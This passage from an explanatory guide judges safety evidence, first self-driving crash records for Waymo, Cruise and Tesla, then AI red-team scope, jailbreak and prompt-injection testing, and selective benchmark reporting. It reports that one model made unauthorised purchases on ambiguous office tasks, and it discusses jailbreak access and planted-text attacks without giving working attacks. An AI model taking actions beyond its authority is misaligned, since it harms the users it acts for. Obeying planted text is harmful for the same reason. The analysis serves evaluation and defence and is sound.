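These ratios (about 5, 25 and 46) measure how often a situation came up, and a car that always changes lanes correctly makes no more mistakes by doing it five times as often. Vogt also had a reason to stress the difficulty of a city that Cruise had chosen. Human drivers' crash rates are a better guide to difficulty, at least for people. On Waymo's published figures, people have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, well below the ratio of 14 between the two companies' crash rates. But Phoenix is an imperfect substitute for Mountain View, where Waymo did much of its Californian testing. The ratio of 14 is also uncertain because Waymo had only four crashes. With three or five, it would have been 19 or 11. Cruise's software may have been worse than Waymo's, and its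 streets were almost certainly harder, but the two effects can't be separated using the reports.

Waymo, by contrast, had run a driverless taxi service since late 2020 in a few square miles of Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Phoenix's suburbs have wide streets, few pedestrians or cyclists and sun almost every day, according to Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*. When Waymo later began driverless tests in San Francisco, it left out downtown.

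The permits that Cruise and Waymo received in 2021 show why naming the city is not enough to describe driving conditions. Cruise could carry passengers in five cars in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in no more than light rain and fog. Waymo could drive at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog, but it had to keep a safety driver in the car. Cruise had talked about starting in the hardest places, but its first passenger service in San Francisco ran only overnight, when the streets were emptiest.

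### Who bears the risk of a hard test

The argument for starting tests in easy places is that the people around a test car did not volunteer to take part. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, notes that American states encouraged road experiments by removing regulatory barriers, and that cities and citizens had little say.

In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over and dragged them. California suspended Cruise's driverless testing permits later that month (*'Robo-Taxi Takeover' Hits Speed Bumps*, Scientific American, 2023). In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write that the dragging probably made the injuries worse. They think this crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down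 both companies' programmes. A company therefore has its own reasons to avoid a hard test that might hurt someone.

Vogt replied that easy miles do not lead to a car that can drive in a city. Starting in a suburb might make sense if a dense area were only 20% harder, but Vogt believed that suburban software needed a complete rebuild before it could handle a city. If he is right, an easy start only delays the risk to bystanders. Waymo's first years offer some support for his view, since almost five years after it began offering rides near Phoenix, it still served only a small part of the area. Full Stack Economics suspects that the main problem was commercial, because most people in the suburbs own cars, and the places where people want taxis, such as the airport and downtown, are chaotic.

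Waymo's later record is evidence against Vogt's argument. Its cars now have injury crashes only 1.2 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so an easy start evidently did not prevent the company from learning to drive in a city. But this record does not prove that an easy start is safer. Uber's fatal crash happened in Tempe, another suburb of Phoenix, and with only two or three companies to compare, luck could explain much of the difference in their records.

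A developer can choose where to test a car separately from how to supervise it. Waymo first drove ordinary customers around San Francisco with safety drivers and removed the drivers later, starting in the less dense parts of the city. California's new rules make every company begin with a safety driver. Some situations are too dangerous to wait for on a road, but engineers can recreate them on a test track, for example by using a dummy to find out what a car does with a person trapped underneath it. An evaluator who accepts safety as the reason for an easy road test should therefore ask what the developer did on tracks and in simulation to cover the hard cases.

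### A procedure for judging a record

Someone who has to judge a developer's road tests can work through four steps:

1. List the test miles by place, type of road, weather and hour, with the failures in each group.
2. Make the same list for the system's operational design domain, which means the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to work, with the expected share of each.
3. Recompute the failure rate using those shares, or, to compare two developers, using one reference mix for both.
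4. Write down every condition of intended use in which the system drove no miles, or too few to estimate a rate.

For the last step, it helps to know how many miles are too few. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. A car that crashed just as often would still have an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash for us to be 95% confident that it crashes no more often than those drivers. A company may have learned a great deal from driving 50,000 miles in fog, but that is too few miles to calculate a useful crash rate.

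Developers rarely publish everything the first step needs. Outsiders can sometimes take the missing numbers from other studies, but doing so requires extra assumptions.

### Tesla's Autopilot on a common mix of roads

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, with and without Autopilot. Up to March 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are rarer, but Tesla did not split its figures by type of road.

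In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) took the missing shares of freeway miles from two other studies. The first recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their other miles on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. The second study recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. They drove 28% of their miles on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

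In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is their crash rate on freeways, the weighted average is

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

which gives 22.3 for freeways and 44.9 for other roads. With the national shares, the rate becomes

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same calculation barely changes the rate without Autopilot (from 48.8 to 49.5), because people drove those miles on a mix close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage for that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, it falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot does worse.

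Goodall also adjusted for age. Fewer than 1% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and young drivers crash most often. The adjustment raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11% both with and without Autopilot, so it matters only when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public.

The 10% result depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. Goodall applies this ratio to both kinds of driving, so the national shares cancel out and any other reference mix would have given the same result. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Goodall took the ratio from a broader group, all crashes that were severe or that a driver would have to report to the police, because this seemed the closest match. The table repeats the calculation with the study's narrower groups.

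| Crashes used for the ratio | Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Autopilot's adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.9 | 47% |
| Severe, including all airbag crashes | 1.8 | 15% |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% |

Crash rates give some reason to doubt Goodall's match. The recorded drivers had 668 crashes of the broad kind per 100 million miles and 27 with airbags, while Teslas without Autopilot had about 49 by Tesla's count, much closer to the airbag figure. But the airbag ratio is based on only about nine crashes, so it is hardly evidence. Goodall's paper gives good reason to distrust the 43%, but the true advantage could be well above or below 10%.

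The adjustment also leaves out conditions for which Goodall had no data. Some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow, so people may do more of the driving themselves in bad weather. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before lane changes and exits, which are riskier. Traffic may also have differed. Much of the road-use data came from around Boston.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past crash rates and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with safety features and one without. It said it had found double-counted crashes, invalid mileage and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared the old numbers with the new. A combined rate should lie between its two component rates, but in eight of the eleven quarters the new rate was higher than both old ones. In another quarter,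 the new rate would be consistent with the old ones only if people had driven about six times as far without safety features as with them, although the cars switch on emergency braking at the start of every trip. The revision raised Autopilot's unadjusted advantage for the same period from 43% to 62%.

Goodall suggests that Tesla may have reclassified some crashes or left some out, but draws no conclusion about its motives. The check is easy to repeat if someone has kept the old numbers. Tesla's are no longer on its website, but they are still available in the Internet Archive.

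### Waymo's cars and matched human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so a comparison with human drivers needs fewer guesses. The main problem is choosing which human drivers to compare with. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on Memphis's surface streets are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers on Boston's. The national average would be wrong by a factor of about three in each city. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all of them at Waymo, have published human crash rates for several urban areas, split into freeways and surface streets. Other companies could also use these rates for a reference mix.

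Waymo's regular comparison with human drivers does not adjust for the time of day, but a newer study of 127 million miles does. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crash 2 to 6 times as often as on average, depending on the city and the day. They drive only 1.5% of their miles in those hours, while Waymo's share is about four times as high. If the night rate is four times the average, people who drove Waymo's hours would crash about 14% more often than people in general, so a comparison that ignores the hour makes Waymo look worse than it should. Waymo counted 359 fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers matched by place, day and hour, and 53% of that reduction was between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

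Part of this advantage arises because the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that an average that includes impaired and distracted drivers shows how people actually drive, not how well they could. Both standards are reasonable. A city that wants fewer injuries needs a comparison with how people actually drive, while a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober friend needs a comparison with unimpaired drivers.

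The choice of area can greatly change the human crash rate that self-driving cars are compared with. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found almost no difference (1.27 in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix), and for all police-reported crashes they found San Francisco safer. They used averages for the whole urban area around each city, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. That probably explains most of the gap, though the two also handle unreported crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco 76% below the human rate, while Waymo puts it 90% below. If Waymo's cars drive mainly in the dense centre, where people crash more often, the human average for the whole area is too low for a fair comparison, and the 76% figure understates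 Waymo's advantage over human drivers.

The independent study acknowledges other gaps. It could not adjust for time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests that the two groups drove on different kinds of street. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The researchers also had to read 736 crash descriptions and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but only two of the 64 crashes happened there, too few to support any conclusion about the city.

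Other methods give similar results overall. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), researchers also found far fewer insurance claims for Waymo than for a human benchmark matched by zip code. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in the places and weather where the cars run. Nobody can say the same about the other companies in Teoh and colleagues' data, because only Waymo published mileage that allowed a comparison.

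### California's new rules

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026 and dropped the disengagement reports. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or loss of performance prevents the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report routine or precautionary takeovers.

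The department says "stakeholders" requested this measure to avoid burdensome reports of harmless events. Companies had complained about disengagement reports for years, so the change suits them. But Koopman had also urged California to stop collecting disengagement data and ask for measures of how safely companies test.

The new measure fixes one problem Koopman described, since a careful safety driver who takes over early no longer worsens the company's numbers. But it lets the company judge whether the system failed. Koopman imagines a safety driver who takes over near a pedestrian, and a simulation then shows that the car would have missed the person by an inch. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The rate of system failures, like the rate of disengagements, will also usually be lower on easy roads.

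Other parts of the rules leave less room for judgement. As the DMV described the proposal in February, companies would report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasted at least half a second and slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second. They would report it only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, but most driverless crashes have happened on roads with lower limits. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 36 of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes and 31 of Waymo's 64 happened where the limit was 25 or less. Hard braking on those streets would go unreported if the final rule keeps the 35 mph threshold.

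Companies must also report their mileage in testing and commercial service, so researchers will be able to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. The department withdrew a draft requirement for companies to list every route and local road their heavy trucks would use, after companies objected to the burden. The first step of the procedure above will therefore still be difficult for outsiders.

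According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000. As calculated above, 50,000 miles is too few to establish that a car crashes less often than human drivers do. The miles are also weak evidence of safety unless they include the conditions in which the cars will be used, so it matters a lot how strictly the department reviews the safety case, the structured argument that each company must now make that its vehicles are safe.

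The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it. A regulator that knows a car has never driven in heavy rain can therefore keep it off the road in those conditions without banning it altogether. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, November 2026) reported that state regulators had barred Waymo from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, which is the kind of restriction the new rules allow. The years of crash data behind Waymo's reputation come mostly from surface streets. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of their comparison because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

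### The first winters

Snow was the largest gap in Waymo's record until recently. Waymo reported in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. By then it had driven over 100 million fully autonomous miles, more than a thousand for every mile in snow. Waymo also practised losing traction on ice at closed tracks and simulated rare snowstorms. This is a sensible way to approach a dangerous condition, but the snow mileage is too small to give a crash rate. The company named Denver, Detroit and Washington as snowy cities where its operations were growing. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reported that the Denver service opened to selected riders on 1 September 2026.

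A good yearly average reveals little about how the cars perform in snow. Suppose 5% of the miles in a winter city are snowy and, for lack of better figures, use Phoenix's injury crash rates: 0.56 per million miles for Waymo and 1.95 for human drivers. Waymo's cars could then crash 50 times as often per mile in snow as on dry roads before their yearly average rose to the human one. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate counts of miles and crashes in snow.

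Waymo may also choose not to drive in the worst weather. It suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area during a storm on 18 November 2026. Five days later it paused rides again because of a stormy forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping is the right decision if the cars are not ready for floods, and Waymo announced it publicly. But stopping also removes the hardest hours from the company's crash record, while the human figures still include everyone who drove through the storm. For Denver, a fair comparison would include only people who drove during the hours Waymo ran, and would also report how many snowy hours it did not run.

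## Judging the scope of a red team

The developer normally sets a red team's scope, which is the equivalent of a road test's record of miles, places and hours. The developer picks a version of the system, decides what counts as a failure, recruits testers and gives them access, and later chooses what to fix and what to publish. An outside firm can negotiate over these points, but before launch it can attack only what the developer gives it access to. After launch, anyone with an account can attack the system, though the terms of use may forbid it.

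### Six early exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from the early years of large language models. One was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In the other five, Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (twice) tested their own systems.

The exercises had little in common apart from the name. In one, testers looked for risks to national security, while in others they looked for "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but two developers red-teamed their models for six or seven months before release. Under the short limits, some testers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and they may never have reached the risks that take longer to expose.

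Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to the release of its full set of 38,961 attacks. All six found problems, including some that more systematic tests had missed, yet no developer decided against releasing its model. The developers may have fixed the problems, and a company that cancels a model has little reason to publish a report about it, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the findings. But the reports often lacked the detail needed to tell whether any fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues also point out that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

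"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that using red-teaming to answer every worry about safety verges on "security theater". Its evidence is what companies chose to disclose about six exercises, so it supports a claim of poor reporting better than one of poor testing.

### What the testers attack

A chatbot consists of a model plus what the developer adds to it, such as instructions, filters that block dangerous answers, and tools like a web browser. An attack on the finished product usually has to get past more defences than an attack on the bare model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which models did office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something it shouldn't have, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of the tests. When OpenAI added the rules about asking permission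 that users get by default, the figure fell to 8.0%.

The product also gives an attacker more ways in, such as getting an assistant that reads email to leak it. So neither the model nor the product is always easier to test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the systems that companies build around it. A developer that sells an email assistant but tests only the underlying model leaves out much of the risk. Testing only the product with every filter switched on doesn't show what happens when a filter fails.

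Outside testers often get a snapshot of the model from before launch, because the final version doesn't exist until late. The snapshot may behave differently from the model customers get. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its last round of safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

A model's name may not show which version someone tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A good red-team result for Fable therefore doesn't carry over to Mythos. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of the earlier Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether the full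 model or a lesser one was answering them.

How much the testers can see matters too. An ordinary user whose request fails sees only a refusal, while a tester with "grey-box" access also sees some of the system's inner workings, such as which filter blocked the request, and can use that to plan the next attempt. Restricting testers to ordinary access makes the test easier for the developer to pass, but it is the right choice for finding out what an ordinary user could do. It also limits the damage if a tester's notes leak.

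### Which failures count

Leaving a weak area out of scope is the simplest way to get a good result, but it can also be a sensible use of limited time. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic prioritized biological weapons when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category and uses biological tests to judge both, because biological threats could do more harm. Google ranked threats for its Gemini 3 Pro model by the harm they might cause, using published research, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, but described its estimates as "highly uncertain". Prioritizing the worst harms is a good reason for a narrow test, but a test limited to biological weapons provides little or no evidence about chemical weapons.

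The law can also narrow a red team's scope. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to check whether a model will produce them.

For each type of threat, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. This is hardest in cybersecurity, where a company's hired security tester and a criminal may make the same request. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they are authorised, which a model often can't verify. If the developer classes such requests as acceptable, its model will have fewer failures. Anthropic was strict with Fable 5 and planned to block this kind of work until it had better ways to restrict access to trusted users. That choice makes the red team's test harder for the model to pass, but it also blocks honest professionals.

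Academic researchers also choose which threats to study. Of 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and just 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private information. A developer that copied these papers' methods would inherit the same emphasis.

Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is in English, which makes the tests easier to pass if a model's safeguards are weaker in other languages. Developers usually say they need people who can judge answers in each language, and this is a fair reason. But in late 2024, Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages.

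### The testers and their time

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes that exercise and two others that brought in people from outside the AI companies. One of them was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked testers for a second event from the 30 best performers.

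Members of the public are likely to notice harms that a developer's own categories leave out, but they are less likely to recognise a subtle error in a laboratory procedure. Experts have gaps too. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red-teaming had limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. A red team is therefore an easy test when its skills don't match the threat, whether its members are amateurs or specialists.

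Time limits can be just as important. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, the model needed 29 hours to break into a test build of a widely used browser and another 12 to adapt its attack to the official release. A one-day limit would have made the model look safer than it was.

Anthropic gave experts up to 16 hours to work on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. People trying to build a weapon could take months, so this low score is weaker evidence of safety than the same score after six months of work would be. However, few experts could give a company six months. Mowshowitz instead complains that Anthropic did not make clear how high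 a score would have led it to treat the model as more dangerous.

Testers' wellbeing is also a reason to keep sessions short. Majumdar and colleagues note that spending time with harmful material can hurt testers psychologically. A developer can respond by rotating testers without shortening the exercise as a whole.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that each attempt to break a safeguard has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so

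chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | If each succeeds 1% of the time | If each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, a tester who stops after ten attempts will find nothing about nine times out of ten, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the tester made many attempts. It takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, and if the rate were only just below 1%, an attacker with 500 attempts would still almost certainly succeed.

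Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the formula assumes. But a hundred slight variations on one bad idea will probably all fail. Some targets are also much easier than others, so an average success rate can be misleading.

GPT-6 Astra's card reports that the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 existing attacks against the model to see whether text planted by an attacker could redirect it while it worked for someone else. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5%. That figure fits at least two explanations, which predict different results for 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If instead 8.5% of the scenarios are easy to break and the rest are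 impossible, 100 attempts would succeed in no more scenarios than 15 did. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, so readers can check whether the curve is flattening. Someone who invents new attacks could succeed more often than either calculation suggests.

Developers have reasons to limit attempts, since each attempt takes computing time and somebody may have to read the answer. Real attackers face limits too, because OpenAI may restrict or ban an account that keeps making dangerous requests. But an attacker can open another account, and thousands of people may be trying at once. A test with 15 attempts is a fine measure of what happens in 15 attempts, but it doesn't measure what happens when attackers make many more.

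### What OpenAI discloses about its outside testers

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's card in September 2026. Four private firms had tried to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to give help OpenAI wants it to refuse. The table applies the questions above to the card's section on jailbreak red-teaming.

| Question | OpenAI's answer for the four firms |
|---|---|
| Version | the model with its safeguards; OpenAI doesn't state whether it was the released version |
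| Threats | jailbreaks that unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task |
| Access | grey-box, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards blocked a request |
| Skills | firms with experience of OpenAI's models, using both people and automated tools; no names or headcount |
| Languages | not stated |
| Time allowed | not stated |
| Attempts allowed | not stated |
| Published result | no jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria; no count of those that fell short |

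OpenAI deserves credit for the access, which made the test harder than an attack by an ordinary customer would be. Its criteria are also reasonable, because a jailbreak that leaves a model too confused to write working code is of little use to a criminal. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured how much ability jailbroken models kept using ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI doesn't state how much ability a model had to keep for the jailbreak to count.

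OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and the company added defences against them. Much of its internal team's work used the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't normally see. The four firms may have found nothing that qualified because they had less access, had less time, attacked an improved version or faced a stricter definition of success. Readers can't tell which from the published account.

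The same section has a more informative result from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The second number matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first.

The card's account of safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help an attacker. That risk is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but it hardly applies to the number of days or the languages. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose the cost of an exercise, which seems safe to reveal, and any major risks that the team knowingly didn't examine.

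### Other developers' claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that internal and external red teams attacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and describes breaking them as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Soon after Fable 5's launch in June, a hacker claimed to have broken them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Disputes like this are hard to settle unless the developer published what would count as a successful attack before the test.

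In September, Anthropic reported that testing of the next version had turned up no jailbreak of "critical severity". OpenAI's result for Astra is similar, since each company reports that nobody met a threshold the company set itself. The two results would be comparable only if the thresholds were equally strict and the testers had similar access and time.

Google has more discretion over whether to use outsiders, because its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". A complaint on Mowshowitz's blog is that Google doesn't name its external testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm the basic facts. OpenAI doesn't name its four firms either. Confidentiality agreements may explain this, but an evaluator should give an unnamed tester less weight than a named one that can publicly disagree.

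### Hours and headcount

Developers like to report how much work went into a red team, but the total hours don't show whether a few people worked for a long time or many worked briefly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, an earlier model, mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 external experts, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). That averages about 12 hours each. Ten people working full-time for three months would also put in roughly 5,000 hours, but they would have time to develop attacks that take longer than 12 hours to build. A large group working briefly might find a wider range of simple failures.

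The number of hours spent testing also doesn't measure how hard the testers' job was. They could spend 5,000 hours repeating attacks that the developer blocked a year ago, or attacking a system that still has all its filters on. They could also spend 5,000 hours with full access to a model's reasoning. These exercises would take the same number of hours but find very different numbers of failures.

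Computing time has the same weakness. One part of the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips. OpenAI counted only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking programs. It also notes that its newer attack programs accomplish more with the same computing budget, so its totals from different years aren't directly comparable.

It still helps to know how much effort a red team made, because an afternoon of testing can't support a strong claim. A better measure of difficulty would be how long testers with stated skills and access took to find the first serious failure. If they found none, the developer could report how long they tried and how many different approaches they used.

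### Testing time before release

A launch date can cut testing short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but it didn't have time to finish testing the model as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. AISI therefore made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. OpenAI reported these limits in the model's system card, as a developer should, but it released the model without the results of the agent tests.

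Outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without a model card, despite promising governments that it would publish information about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

When Google's model card appeared, it lacked details of red-teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that this suggested Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still hadn't finished them. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google had the results but was holding them back until the model reached all its users. Google was calling the release a "preview" at the time, but people could already use it. The lack of a published result is weak evidence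 that a test wasn't done, as the economic models of silence would predict.

A developer can have good reasons for a short testing period. OpenAI can replay old jailbreaks against a new model automatically, and its outside testing firms already know its policies and safeguards from earlier launches. A small update may also need less new testing than a new model. An evaluator can check these explanations by asking when each team got access, which version it had, what it had planned to test and what it had not finished by launch day.

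## Judging which evaluations a model release reports

Developers can report more than red-teaming results about a new language model. Alongside the system card, they usually publish a shorter announcement comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of competitors. They can report results selectively in both.

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can publish a table of only the 10 that its own model won. Both tables will be accurate, but each will show a different clear winner. A reader can detect the selection only by looking for the missing benchmarks.

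### A comparison in five steps

1. List every evaluation in the announcement and the system card, including those in footnotes and appendices, with the version of each test.
2. Compare the list with the developer's previous release and with rivals' releases from the same months.
3. Mark each test that the developer dropped, added or moved to a less visible place, such as a footnote.
4. Look for independent scores on the missing tests.
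5. Ask whether an innocent reason explains each change.

A developer may drop a test for many innocent reasons. The test may have become too easy to separate good models, or people may have found mistakes in it. It may cost too much to run again, or it may need images that the new model can't process. Rivals' releases help check these explanations. If every developer drops a test within a few months, it is probably no longer useful. If only one developer drops it, and that developer trailed its rivals on it last time, an evaluator should ask for the missing score.

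In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan noticed that OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 that March. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. Opus had scored at least 95% on three of them (GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), which left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain the omission of the fourth, BIG-Bench-Hard, because Opus scored 86.8% on it, the same as on MMLU, which OpenAI did include. OpenAI may have left it out from habit, since it hadn't used BIG-Bench-Hard when it announced GPT-4 either.

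Readers also need to check which versions of rival models a table includes. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan found scores for both models. Chan doesn't think Anthropic was unreasonable, because OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, and Anthropic mentioned the higher numbers in a footnote.

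### Anthropic's two latest releases

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, each with a matching version of Mythos. A quick first step is to compare the subjects each announcement features. The September column draws on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

| Subject | Fable 5.1, September | Fable 5.2, November | What changed |
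|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | "most advanced" for coding | separate heading; 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | new test |
| Office work | "most advanced" for knowledge work | "a new bar" in finance | narrower claim |
| Science | heading on scientific research | heading on science and engineering | wider subject |
| Cybersecurity | no separate heading | separate heading | more prominent |
| Mythos | separate heading | no separate heading | less prominent |

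The addition of the new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, has an innocent explanation. The coding company Cognition launched it on 27 October, so Anthropic couldn't have included it in September. The test grades a model's changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, but a new test can't measure progress since the last release unless the developer also runs the old model on it.

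The change from knowledge work to finance matters more than the missing Mythos heading, since Mythos shares its underlying model with Fable. An evaluator should find the tests behind September's broader claim and check whether Anthropic reported them again in November. If it did, only the advertising changed. If it dropped them while rivals still reported them, the evaluator should ask why Anthropic dropped them.

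Headings show what a developer wants to emphasise, but a result can appear under any of them or only in the system card. Tests of prompt injection, the planted-text attack that Gray Swan tried on GPT-6 Astra, have no heading in the November announcement but do have a section in the system card, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review. Biological threats and influence campaigns have sections there too. OpenAI also reported Gray Swan's results in a system card, so Anthropic's choice was not unusual. Anthropic's card also covers a report on Mythos 5.2 by METR, an outside evaluator, which is a good place to start the fourth step.

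None of these changes suggests that Anthropic hid a bad result. An evaluator would next repeat the comparison for each named test.

### How much developers' lists differ

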